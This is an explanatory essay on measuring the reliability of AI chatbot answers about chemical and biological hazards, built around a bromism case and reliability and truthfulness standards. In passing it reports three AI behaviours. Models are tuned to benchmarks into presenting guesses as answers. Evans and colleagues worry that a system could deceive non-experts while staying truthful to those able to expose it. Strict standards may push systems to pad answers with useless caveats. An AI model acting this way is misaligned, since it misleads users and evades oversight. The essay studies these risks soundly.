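# How reliable AI answers about chemical and biological hazards should be, and how to measure it

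## What a hazard question is and what a reliable answer to it would be

A hazard question is one whose answer guides how someone avoids, contains or responds to a chemical or biological danger. Examples include whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, what to do about a broken flask of solvent, and whether a child who has eaten a berry needs to go to hospital. People have long consulted labels, poison centres, safety officers and doctors about such questions, and they now also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that generate text after training on a very large body of writing. A wrong answer can lead to injury, and so can a true answer that leaves out a warning. Informed people disagree about how reliable chatbots' answers should be compared with those of human experts, partly because they define "reliable" differently.

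### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day of admission he had auditory and visual hallucinations and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His chloride reading was falsely high, which happens with the standard assay when the blood contains a lot of bromide. A bromide test measured 1,700 milligrams per litre, where the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. He had bromism, a poisoning caused by taking in bromide over a long period. He recovered over three weeks in hospital with fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic drug.

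As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that all the advice was about the sodium. So he decided to cut out the chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The poisoning is well documented, but the chatbot's part in it is not. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they write that they will never know with certainty what output the man received. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. While recovering from a psychosis, he told them he remembered reading there that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors' sentence reporting this is ambiguous, because it ends "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* treats that remark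 as the doctors' own comment, while Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* treats it as something the man had read and disregarded. If the second reading is right, the chatbot supplied some of the context and the man bears a good part of the fault. Only the missing log could settle which reading is correct. Other accounts leave out the doubt altogether. For example, Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) states flatly that the AI recommended the swap.

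To try to reconstruct the man's exchange, the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why the user wanted to know. The doctors presume a medical professional would have asked. The check was informal and the man may have worded his question differently, so it makes his account plausible but does not confirm it.

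There are other reasons to be cautious about assigning blame. The Psychiatric Times commentary suggests that a man who distilled his own water for fear of contamination may already have had undiagnosed paranoid tendencies (the case report mentions the distilling but doesn't attribute it to that fear). The commentary also collects cases of bromism that didn't involve AI, including people who had taken too much of a bromide-based stomach remedy, a cola or an imported teething product. For decades, shops had sold products that could cause bromism, and labels had not adequately warned people.

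The answer the doctors obtained is defensible as chemistry. Bromide can replace chloride in some settings, and a chemist who asked the question might have wanted that answer, but it was dangerous for someone planning his meals. When journalists repeated the test, the answers also differed with context. Futurism's *Bro Moment* reports that the question, with no mention of food, produced sodium bromide as a substitute, then a request for context, and no warning. For *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, a reporter asked the free version of ChatGPT how to replace chloride in his diet. The reply began with a request to clarify his goal, and it listed bromide only under cleaning and disinfecting. These are single tries, perhaps on different versions of the product, so they cannot show how often a few words change the outcome.

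For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question and five common health questions in October 2026. None made the man's mistake. He writes that the problem now is what the chatbots leave out.

### Who is asking

The salt question shows that the same words can need different answers depending on who asks. Four kinds of people often ask questions in hazard work, and they differ mostly in what they can supply for themselves.

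A householder usually cannot check the answer and often does not know which details matter. The man in the case had studied enough nutrition at college to frame an experiment but not to see its danger. A householder therefore needs an unprompted warning, plain instructions, and a clear statement of when to stop reading and call someone. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, referred Live Science to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosis or treatment and users should not rely on the output as their sole source of information. Those terms may matter in court, but they do not help a person who has no other source open at the time.

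More warnings do not always make an answer better, though. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a patient who asks for the side effects of a new antidepressant and gets a long list. Such lists often don't make clear how common or serious each effect is, and the patient may be too frightened to start the treatment. An answer about a household chemical can fail in the same way if it lists the one danger that matters eleventh out of fifteen.

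A laboratory worker knows the vocabulary and may have a safety data sheet and a safety officer within reach. The worker typically asks which precautions a task needs. LabSafety Bench, a set of test questions on laboratory safety, covers questions of this kind. Completeness matters most, because the worker will carry out whatever the answer lists, and a list with only four of the five necessary precautions can look complete.

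Emergency responders have a different problem because they often do not yet know what the substance is. They need first actions that are safe for several possible substances, given in the right order, along with the observation that would change the advice. Getting no answer also hurts them the most, because they have to act within the next few minutes regardless.

Clinicians also asked hazard questions in the bromide case. They consulted Poison Control and UpToDate, a clinical reference work, which helped them settle on bromism as the most likely cause. A clinician can use an answer that ranks several explanations and includes a test to distinguish between them. That test and the clinician's colleagues can each catch a bad suggestion before it reaches the patient.

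That last difference affects how good an answer has to be. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents should have to be more reliable when humans review their work less. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. The paper says that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. A chatbot that only gives advice would count as an assistant by that test, because a human decides what to do. But a householder who cannot judge the advice provides very little review, so in practice the chatbot's answer determines what they do.

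### What reliability consists of

*Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), calls a system reliable when its outputs consistently meet a specific, well-defined set of requirements, including in settings that are new to it. For hazard questions, the requirement is that a person can safely act on the answer, so reliability is how consistently a system gives such answers across questions, wordings and repeated attempts. It has several components, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

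*Accuracy* is the share of answers that agree with an answer key, meaning the reference answers or marking criteria used to score a test. Depending on what the key contains, accuracy can miss an *omission*, which is an answer whose statements are true but which leaves out a warning or step the person needed. The reply the doctors got from ChatGPT 3.5 was an omission, but it would have received full marks under a key that listed only the acceptable substitutes for chloride. To catch omissions, the people who write the key have to decide in advance what each answer must include and for whom.

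*Severity weighting* means counting an error in proportion to the harm that would follow if someone acted on it. Sending a person to hospital for a trivial exposure is a mistake. Telling someone with a serious exposure to wait until morning is a worse one (this is under-triage, advising less urgent care than the case requires). Rabanser and colleagues do this for the rules that an agent breaks in the course of a task. They give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to whether its severity is low, medium or high, and compute

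safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations).

A system with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 by this formula, the same as a system with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. Weighting high-severity violations four times as heavily may suit the refund and flight-booking tasks on which they tested the formula. It is hard to defend for hazard answers, where a low-severity violation might mean a wasted trip to the pharmacy and a high-severity one a death. A test of those answers would need a much steeper scale. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare catastrophes.

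*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, testers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, the gap in that bin is zero. A system that is right on 94 questions out of 100 and attaches "94% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user cannot tell which six answers to distrust. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one.

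*Abstention is* declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information. It differs from refusing because the answer could help someone do harm, which a system may do even when it has a good answer. Asking what the user means to do, as ChatGPT did when the reporter mentioned his diet, is similar to abstention because it postpones the answer until there is enough information to give one.

*Consistency* is giving the same correct advice when a question is repeated or reworded. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency across repeated runs by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and averaging over tasks. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that always fails also scores 1, so their measure doesn't require the repeated advice to be correct, as the definition here does.

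Small error rates add up quickly over repeated use. If a system has a 98% chance of answering any given question correctly and its errors are independent, the chance of ten right answers in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Nearly one run of ten in five contains a mistake. This figure depends heavily on independence. The same 98% could come from a system that always gets the same two questions in a hundred wrong. Repeating any of the other 98 would then never produce an error, but everyone who asked one of those two would get bad advice every time. Consistent errors like these are easier to find and repair, but a user can't expose them by asking again, and may take the repeated wrong answer for confirmation.

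*Robustness to wording* is the part of consistency that concerns reworded questions. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because this ratio compares averages, individual answers can change without affecting it. If paraphrasing corrects five answers and makes five others wrong, the ratio is still 1. For hazard questions, it would be better to count how many are answered correctly under every wording, since someone dealing with a spill uses only one wording and can't know whether it is one that gets the right answer.

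### Scoring a test that permits "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. They argue that developers who tune models to these tests are in effect training them to present guesses as answers.

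Their remedy is a scoring rule with a confidence target t, a number between 0 and 1 that the instructions state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the system's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which works out to (p − t)/(1 − t). That is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The system does best by answering when it is more than t confident and abstaining otherwise. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent version, in which every score is multiplied by (1 − t): a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the expected score is simply p − t.

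The target is a way of stating how bad an error is. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. At t = 0.99 one wrong answer cancels 99. Someone who thinks acting on a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good should set t at 0.99.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two systems take the same test of 100 hazard questions. System A answers all of them and gets 94 right and 6 wrong. System B answers 80, gets 79 right and 1 wrong, and abstains on 20.

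| Confidence target t | Penalty per wrong answer | System A | System B | A system that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 94 | 79 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88 | 78 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −500 | −20 | 0 |

A scores higher on plain accuracy, the two tie at a target of 0.75, and B is well ahead at 0.9. They tie at 0.75 because A has 15 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones than B, so its extra answers were right three times in four. Those answers put A ahead only when the target is below 0.75. (The preprint of Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses. With a penalty of 2, A would still be ahead, by 82 to 77.) At 0.99 both systems score worse than one that never answers. This happens to any system once the target exceeds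 its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, which is 94% for A and 98.75% for B.

The rule leaves out two things that matter more for hazards than for trivia. First, it treats all errors alike. If A's six mistakes were all overcautious and B's single mistake was to tell a person with a serious exposure to stay at home, the scores in the table would not change. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they set the idea aside as impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

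The other gap is that abstentions carry no penalty. That is reasonable if the person can ring a poison centre, but too lenient if they are alone with a spill and no telephone signal. Suppose each abstention loses 2 points, for the harm of leaving someone without help. At t = 0.9, B then drops from 70 to 30 and A, at 40, is ahead again, as it would be with any penalty above 1.5 points. A good deal of the disagreement about AI and hazard advice is about how large this penalty should be, which depends on what happens to people who get no answer.

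Models may not follow the rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that an incentive to abstain below t does not help if a model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. Even a model with sound confidence estimates may not abstain when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for errors in the prompt step by step. The models' stated confidence stayed steady, and they kept giving wrong answers even where the penalty far outweighed the possible reward. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results for Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, which abstained more often as the threshold in its instructions rose. Without such instructions, it kept answering until its confidence had fallen to about 39%.

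Thirty-nine percent is a very low bar for advice about poison, and no householder will add a confidence target to a question. The developer can set one in the background instructions, as the proposal of Kalai and colleagues allows. Otherwise the model's default applies, so a test for hazard use should measure the default too. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) shows one way to do this, using products that look up documents before they answer. It sent the products plain questions and afterwards applied a penalty of 4 points per error, which corresponds to a target of 80%. This measured how the products abstain in the form the public gets.

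### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models become more reliable as they become more capable. If that happened automatically, much of this apparatus would be unnecessary. They group twelve measures under consistency, robustness, predictability (which covers calibration and discrimination) and safety. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks whose answer key had passed an earlier check by other researchers. Each model attempted each task five times, and again with five paraphrases of the instructions.

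Their main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Among the components of reliability, calibration improved noticeably in recent models and rule violations became rarer, but consistency of outcome stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Sensitivity to paraphrase still varied considerably between models, but most models coped well when the experimenters made their tools fail, which might seem the harder test.

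It is uncertain how far these results apply to hazard advice, because none of the tests included questions about chemicals. Two-thirds of the consistency part of the overall score measures whether the agent took similar steps and used similar computing resources each time, so the finding of slow progress overstates the problem for someone with a spill, who cares only about the final answer. The separate result on outcomes is the relevant one, and it is also poor. The tests may also have overestimated reliability. Where they could, the experimenters switched off the randomness with which models usually choose their words, and they note that reliability could be lower with it on.

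They also address the objection that reliability is redundant, because a model that is always right is automatically consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence. They agree that this is true of a perfectly accurate model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways, one only on a known set of tasks and the other on any task. Some models may already be accurate enough on easy hazard questions for the objection to have force. But the questions that lead to injuries are more likely to be unusual ones, such as a question about a man's plan to remove chloride from his food, and high average accuracy is weak evidence that a model will answer those correctly.

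None of these measures determines how high the confidence target should be, or what the person who asked loses when the system abstains. There are three main views on this. One is that AI systems should exceed the expert baseline, meaning the measured performance of qualified people on the same questions under stated conditions, before the public relies on them for hazard advice. Another is that they need only match a competent expert, or even just improve on whatever help the person would otherwise have had. The most restrictive is that a human specialist should make the decision however well the system scores, and that the system should direct the person to one.

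## The case for requiring more of AI than of human experts

A poison specialist who gives reckless advice can lose their reputation and job, but a chatbot has neither to lose. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives this difference as one reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. The paper predates ChatGPT, and the best-known language model at the time, GPT-3, was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. It is mainly about lies, meaning falsehoods selected because they benefit the speaker, such as a sales system's claims about its product. A chatbot that gives bad advice about a spill has usually made a mistake. But the proposed standard applies regardless of motive, so it covers mistakes too, and most of the paper's reasons for it also apply to hazard questions.

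### Why the standard might differ

Evans and colleagues' first reason is that ordinary accountability does not fully reach AI systems. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a program. Social disapproval works on people because they care what others think of them. With an AI system, the public can disapprove of whoever deployed it, but may not know who that was or whether they could have prevented the falsehood. Evans and colleagues conclude that higher standards might make up for these weaker controls. Developers could instead be made to answer for their systems' ordinary mistakes, as employers answer for their employees' mistakes. The argument therefore shows that AI advice needs some extra control, but not that this control must be a lower error rate.

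Their second reason is that high standards may be easier to meet and enforce for AI than for people, and may restrict freedom less. Scientists and lawyers who speak in court train for years to avoid false statements and still make them, whereas AI may eventually make fewer mistakes than experts in many fields. Developers might build systems that cannot fall below the standard even when someone instructs them to. Limiting what a machine may say also restricts freedom less than limiting what a person may say. Checking is easier too, because a company can record everything a system writes and automate much of the review, while few people would accept such surveillance. This last point is the strongest for hazard advice, because testers can ask a chatbot ten thousand questions before every release, far more than anyone could ask a toxicologist before every shift.

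The third part of the argument is that standards can rise over time. Regulators could start leniently and tighten the rules as the technology improves, so that the cost of compliance never drives useful systems off the market. Evans and colleagues make an exception for uses where a falsehood would do very great harm. For those uses, they would set a minimum standard regardless of what current systems can achieve, and they think it is good if systems that fall short are not deployed. Advice about poisoning is plausibly such a use, but whether keeping AI out would be good depends on what people would do without its advice.

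### Negligent falsehoods

The standard is that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such.

An evaluator therefore first estimates how likely the statement is to be false, given everything now known, including facts that came out later. The acceptable level of doubt depends on the subject and on how confidently the system made the statement. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if the system presented it as settled. The evaluator then asks whether the system should have avoided the statement, given the information it had, the information its developer should have supplied, and what other current systems can work out. Without the comparison to other systems, a company could excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak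 model.

Evans and colleagues describe an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would answer a question about the same hats much more accurately or reply "I don't know". Evaluators could instead have human judges and benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and call it negligent if both scores fall below a threshold.

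A negligent falsehood is much easier to judge than a lie, because it can be judged from the statement, its context and the state of knowledge. Showing that someone lied requires knowing what they believed, and it is unclear whether current AI systems have beliefs in the relevant sense. Even if they do, a developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. A rule that systems may assert only what they believe would also reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Harm is hard to judge too, because it requires tracing what happened after the conversation.

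They acknowledge that if every system makes the same mistake, comparing them will not make any of them look negligent. They suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison. The problem is serious for hazard advice, since models that learned from much the same text may share the same gaps, and an error is no less harmful to the person who acts on it because other systems make it too. This weakness also means that "no negligent falsehoods" is a different requirement from "better than experts". A system could meet the first while doing worse than a poison centre, so anyone who wants AI to exceed the expert baseline still has to measure the experts.

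Leaving out harm has a price as well. Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise steeply with severity, but they define severity as distance from the truth. One of their suggestions is to score each claim as

degree of falsehood = (1 − accuracy)^a,

where a larger *a* puts more weight on gross falsehoods. With a = 1, ten statements that are each 0.8 accurate add up to 2, twice the score of one completely false statement. With a = 3 they add up to only 0.08, and the single gross falsehood dominates. That may be right for propaganda. For hazard advice, distance from the truth is a poor guide to danger. A chatbot that gets the century of bromine's discovery wrong has stated a plain falsehood and hurt nobody, while one that is almost right about when a cough needs a doctor may cost someone their life. They allow that later standards might take harm into account. A hazard standard would need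 severity weighting from the beginning.

### Checks before and after release

Evans and colleagues propose certification bodies to test a system before release and adjudication bodies to rule on statements that people challenge afterwards.

Certifiers would measure a system's average rate of negligent falsehoods and also search for its worst ones. When errors are rare, measuring the average takes many inputs, which must resemble what real users type. If a system states one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs, the test needs at least several thousand inputs, and far more to verify the failure rates required in aviation. Evans and colleagues doubt that any system can avoid every negligent falsehood, so they suggest a weaker worst-case guarantee, that a system should never lie to defend an earlier mistake. To test this, evaluators would ask follow-up questions after each wrong answer and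 check that the system corrects itself when the evidence contradicts it. This would be useful in hazard work, where the follow-up may come from someone who acted on the first answer and now feels dizzy.

Adjudicators have the advantage of seeing real conversations. To keep costs down, they could screen most complaints with software and reserve full investigations, with expert panels and published reasons, for difficult ones. Evans and colleagues also suggest searching a new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, with users' consent, and having independent organisations try to provoke falsehoods from released systems, much as consumer groups test products.

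The bromism case shows that an adjudication system for hazard advice would need to retain conversations, which raises privacy problems, and would need doctors and poison centres to report cases that patients had not connected with a chatbot. Without a record of the man's conversation with ChatGPT, an adjudicator would have had no statement to rule on, and the man, who suspected his neighbour, didn't complain about the advice.

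### Errors that reach everyone

A separate argument for a higher standard is that many people consult the same AI system, so a single flaw can mislead all of them. Suppose 100,000 people ask a hazard question, each of a different specialist, and each specialist has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About 1,000 people will get bad advice, and the number will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. Suppose instead that one AI system answers everyone, and that it is wrong about 1% of question types, in the same way every time. It will mislead nobody on 99 types out of 100, but all 100,000 people who ask about the remaining type. Over 100 question types, each asked 100,000 times, the specialists and the system will each give about 100,000 wrong answers out of ten million.

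Concentrated errors are worse than scattered ones until someone notices them. Two independent specialists would both be wrong only one time in 10,000, but asking the same system twice does not provide that safeguard. The damage is also harder to predict. The specialists' mistakes are spread over trivial and serious questions, while the system's mistakes might all be about stain removal, or all about whether a child needs to go to hospital. If each question type is equally likely to be the faulty one, the expected harm is the same for the specialists and the system. But a regulator who particularly wants to avoid mass poisonings has reason to demand a lower error rate from the system.

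Testing and reporting change the comparison. A tester who asks the system one question of each type will find its fault within a hundred questions, whereas the specialists have no single fault to find. Reports of harm also form a clearer pattern for the system. If one wrong answer in a thousand leads to a report, the specialists' errors produce about one report for each question type, while the system's produce about a hundred reports of the same mistake. One repair then fixes the answer for everyone. If it comes halfway through the period, the system finishes with 50,000 wrong answers and the specialists with 100,000, so on these assumptions concentration is an advantage overall.

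These assumptions are generous, however. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), observes that biases in AI models often come to light only after long use, when the pattern looks too regular to be a fluke and an outcry makes the company investigate. With hazard advice, that pattern would consist of people injured in the meantime. A new version of the model may also bring new faults, which would take time to find in turn. And if a chatbot is at all sensitive to wording, a specialist who checks it may never see the answer that a householder gets, because specialists tend to word questions differently. Evans and colleagues fear that a system could do this deliberately, deceiving people who know little and telling the truth to those who could expose it.

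The contrast between people and machines is also less sharp than in the example. Specialists learn from the same textbooks and consult the same databases, so their errors are not independent. A product label with a missing warning misleads everyone who relies on it, as the labels on bromide remedies did for decades. Chatbots do not always repeat their mistakes, so in how consistently it errs, an AI system is somewhere between an adviser and a printed reference work. The argument from scale therefore supports testing by question type, collecting reports and making quick repairs more clearly than it supports a lower average error rate. It does support a lower rate for the most serious questions, because nobody should have to wait for a hundred injuries before the pattern is noticed.

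### What a strict standard could do to the answers

A developer who faces penalties for false statements can easily avoid them by having its system say less. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful, and that under their rules an unconfident statement is always less likely to count as negligent than a confident one. They see a risk that systems will add caveats to every answer, and that people will ignore them as they ignore terms of service. They reply that users find caveats irritating and will prefer systems that use few of them.

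This reply relies on the market, and elsewhere they doubt that the market will supply enough truthfulness, partly because customers cannot detect every falsehood. Since customers can easily detect caveats, the market may remove necessary ones along with the useless ones. A strict standard encourages caveats, and the two pressures may not balance at the right point. "This may be hazardous in some circumstances" is true of nearly everything under a kitchen sink, so it tells the user little. Vague answers can also mislead, because someone who thinks of the chatbot as well informed may take "it is unclear whether this is harmful" to mean that it probably isn't. One remedy is to extend the penalty for abstentions to answers that are too vague to act on.

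The standard has a bigger gap for hazard questions. It applies only to what a system asserts, so it doesn't cover how a listener will interpret the words, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. The reply that ChatGPT 3.5 gave the doctors in the bromism case would probably have passed, because its fault was an omission. A system can also state only truths and still leave someone with a false belief, through its choice of truths or through an inference the person is likely to make. Evans and colleagues recognize this and describe a "broad" truthfulness that would also require systems to be clear, informative and not misleading, but they set it aside as too vague to enforce.

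They instead propose *truthfulness amplification*, which means questioning the system about its own answer. A user might ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether an outside auditor would call the answer misleading. A system that had left out something important would then have to admit it or state a falsehood. This could work well for a suspicious user, but the man with the sodium bromide had no suspicions about his plan. Having testers ask such questions before release would be more useful. Testing is also easier for hazard advice than for politics, because experts can often agree on which warnings belong in the answer key, at least for the questions that someone thought to include.

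A certificate could make these gaps more dangerous by increasing trust. Evans and colleagues concede that if people come to rely on AI statements, the remaining falsehoods may do more damage, but they argue that total harm should still fall in most cases and that high-stakes uses need further precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a system's answers are wrong and 10% of users act on them without checking. Then 0.5% of users act on a wrong answer. If certification cuts the error rate to 1% but 60% of users now act without checking, that share rises to 0.6%. Because harm depends on both the error rate and how often users act without checking, the standard for hazard advice should be stricter than the accuracy figures alone would suggest.

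### Who decides what is true

Any standard of truth needs judges, and Evans and colleagues themselves warn that the judging could be captured. A government or company might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings would then serve as precedents or as training data for automated judges. An honest body could also do harm by sticking to its view after the evidence had changed.

Most household hazard questions have uncontroversial answers, which limits the danger, but some do not. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a public health agency that wanted to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne, a claim that was hard to verify at the time. Manufacturers also have an interest in what AI systems say about their products, just as the tobacco industry had an interest in what people were told about cigarettes in the 1950s.

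The proposed safeguards are to let systems state almost any view if they attach suitable caveats, to let evidence override precedent, and to have several evaluating bodies or a decentralised one. Having more bodies makes it harder for one actor to control them all, but easier to capture one of them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a related choice about how AI systems should reason. A "Platonic" approach sets formal standards of correctness, while a "Liberal" one sets procedures that protect collective inquiry, including attention to where a claim comes from. Hazard advice seems to need some of each. The answer key can be strict where experts agree. If they disagree, a system can recommend the precaution that makes sense on either view and say who disputes what. In an emergency, such as a room full of fumes, it should give the instruction first and mention the dispute afterwards,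 if at all.

### Is it a double standard?

Many people think it is unfair to hold AI to a higher standard. The Observer's *Biased machines may be easier to fix than biased humans* reports AI researchers' complaint that a death caused by a self-driving car provokes an outcry, while nearly 40,000 people a year die in ordinary crashes in the United States. In *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, Miessler (2025) responds to the criticism that AI gives different answers to the same question. He argues that a hundred security experts would also differ on how to do an assessment, and so would one expert who repeated it ten times. He offers no data, but it is reasonable to ask that experts' inconsistency be measured too if inconsistency is grounds for rejecting a chatbot.

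In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo describes experiments in which participants were less forgiving of machines than of humans after accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt. This helps explain why people demand a higher standard of AI, but it doesn't justify one, since the participants may have been biased.

Philosophers have mostly argued about transparency, meaning how well others can see why a decision was made. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued in 2019 that it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI than from humans, because human reasoning is opaque too, since people often make up their reasons afterwards. *Non-Asimov Explanations* (2021) similarly argues that lawyers and regulators' first instinct is to accept human explanations and reject those from AI, although human explanations give a false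 sense of certainty.

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, accepts that people are opaque too but denies that this settles whether AI should meet a higher standard. Human thought processes are relatively stable, uniform and safe because they evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different goals, so the same degree of opacity can hide stranger failures. The equivalent in hazard work would be that toxicologists make mostly familiar mistakes, and hospitals have built their checks around them. Those checks may not catch a chatbot that gives correct chemistry but doesn't ask why the user wants to know, as happened in the bromism doctors' test. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI lacks markers of failure, the signs that would show a listener when to doubt it.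 He recommends treating its output as one reason among others. A clinician can do that, but a householder may have no other reasons to weigh it against.

The arguments of Hill and Lange support a higher standard of proof for AI, with more testing before release and more monitoring afterwards, but the required error rate could still equal that of human experts. If an unfamiliar adviser and a familiar one both err 1% of the time, they are equally accurate, but it takes more evidence to establish that figure for the unfamiliar one. The need for extra proof might be temporary. Hill says that if there were one kind of AI, changing as slowly as people do and observed for long enough to be as predictable, there might be no relevant difference left. Evans and colleagues instead expect the standard to become more demanding as the systems improve.

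Neither position fully answers the complaint about self-driving cars, which is that people are hurt while everyone waits for a better machine. The same problem arises with chatbots, because a householder whose chatbot isn't allowed to answer will search the web or guess.

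## The case for matching a competent expert or beating the available alternative

People who object to waiting for better AI usually have one of two standards in mind, and often switch between them. *Parity* requires an AI system to do as well as a competent expert would on the same question. *Improvement on the alternative* requires it only to do better than whatever the person would otherwise use, which might be a specialist, a web search or a guess. Suppose a chatbot gets 3% of hazard questions wrong and a specialist gets 1% wrong. The chatbot fails the parity test, but it passes the second test for a householder who would have guessed and been wrong 20% of the time. It fails both tests for someone who would have called the specialist.

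### The careful and competent driver

British law on self-driving cars contains both standards. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. Self-driving cars could meet either aim without meeting the other. If they drove slightly better than average and mostly replaced tired and drunk drivers, they would make the roads safer while still being less safe than a careful driver. Cars as safe as a careful driver could still increase casualties if enough people switched to them from trains.

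The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper containing the draft principles, sets the standard at "equivalent to" a careful and competent driver, although the Act would allow a higher one. This standard is above that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. The Department decided against a higher standard because nobody has defined what it would be, and because a stricter test would delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they might bring. When an earlier government consulted on much the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

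A call for evidence in 2025 produced no clear definition of "careful and competent", so the Department describes the standard through ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results, some local collision records are unreliable, and crash figures are available only after the decision to authorise. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

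"Competent expert" is just as vague in hazard advice. It could mean a newly qualified pharmacist or a senior toxicologist, either of them fresh or at the end of a night shift. The choice of expert can decide whether a system meets the standard. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* discusses a small comparison of OpenAI's o1 model with two doctors on 76 emergency cases. With only the triage information, o1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 67.1% of cases, one doctor in 55.3% and the other in 50.0%. A system that scored 53% would have beaten only one of the doctors.

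Supporters of parity can reply that a tester can remove the vagueness by stating who the experts are and how they worked. Similarly, under one of the draft principles, comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The equivalent for hazard advice would be a comparison with rested specialists who have their usual reference works and answer questions like those people really ask.

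Describing competence through behaviour would also partly suit hazard advice, because an examiner can see from a transcript whether a chatbot asked what a substance was for before suggesting a substitute. This check would have caught the reply the doctors obtained in the bromism case. But the Department assumes that good driving behaviour makes roads safe, and the corresponding assumption about chatbots is weaker, since a chatbot could ask all the right questions and then give the wrong instruction.

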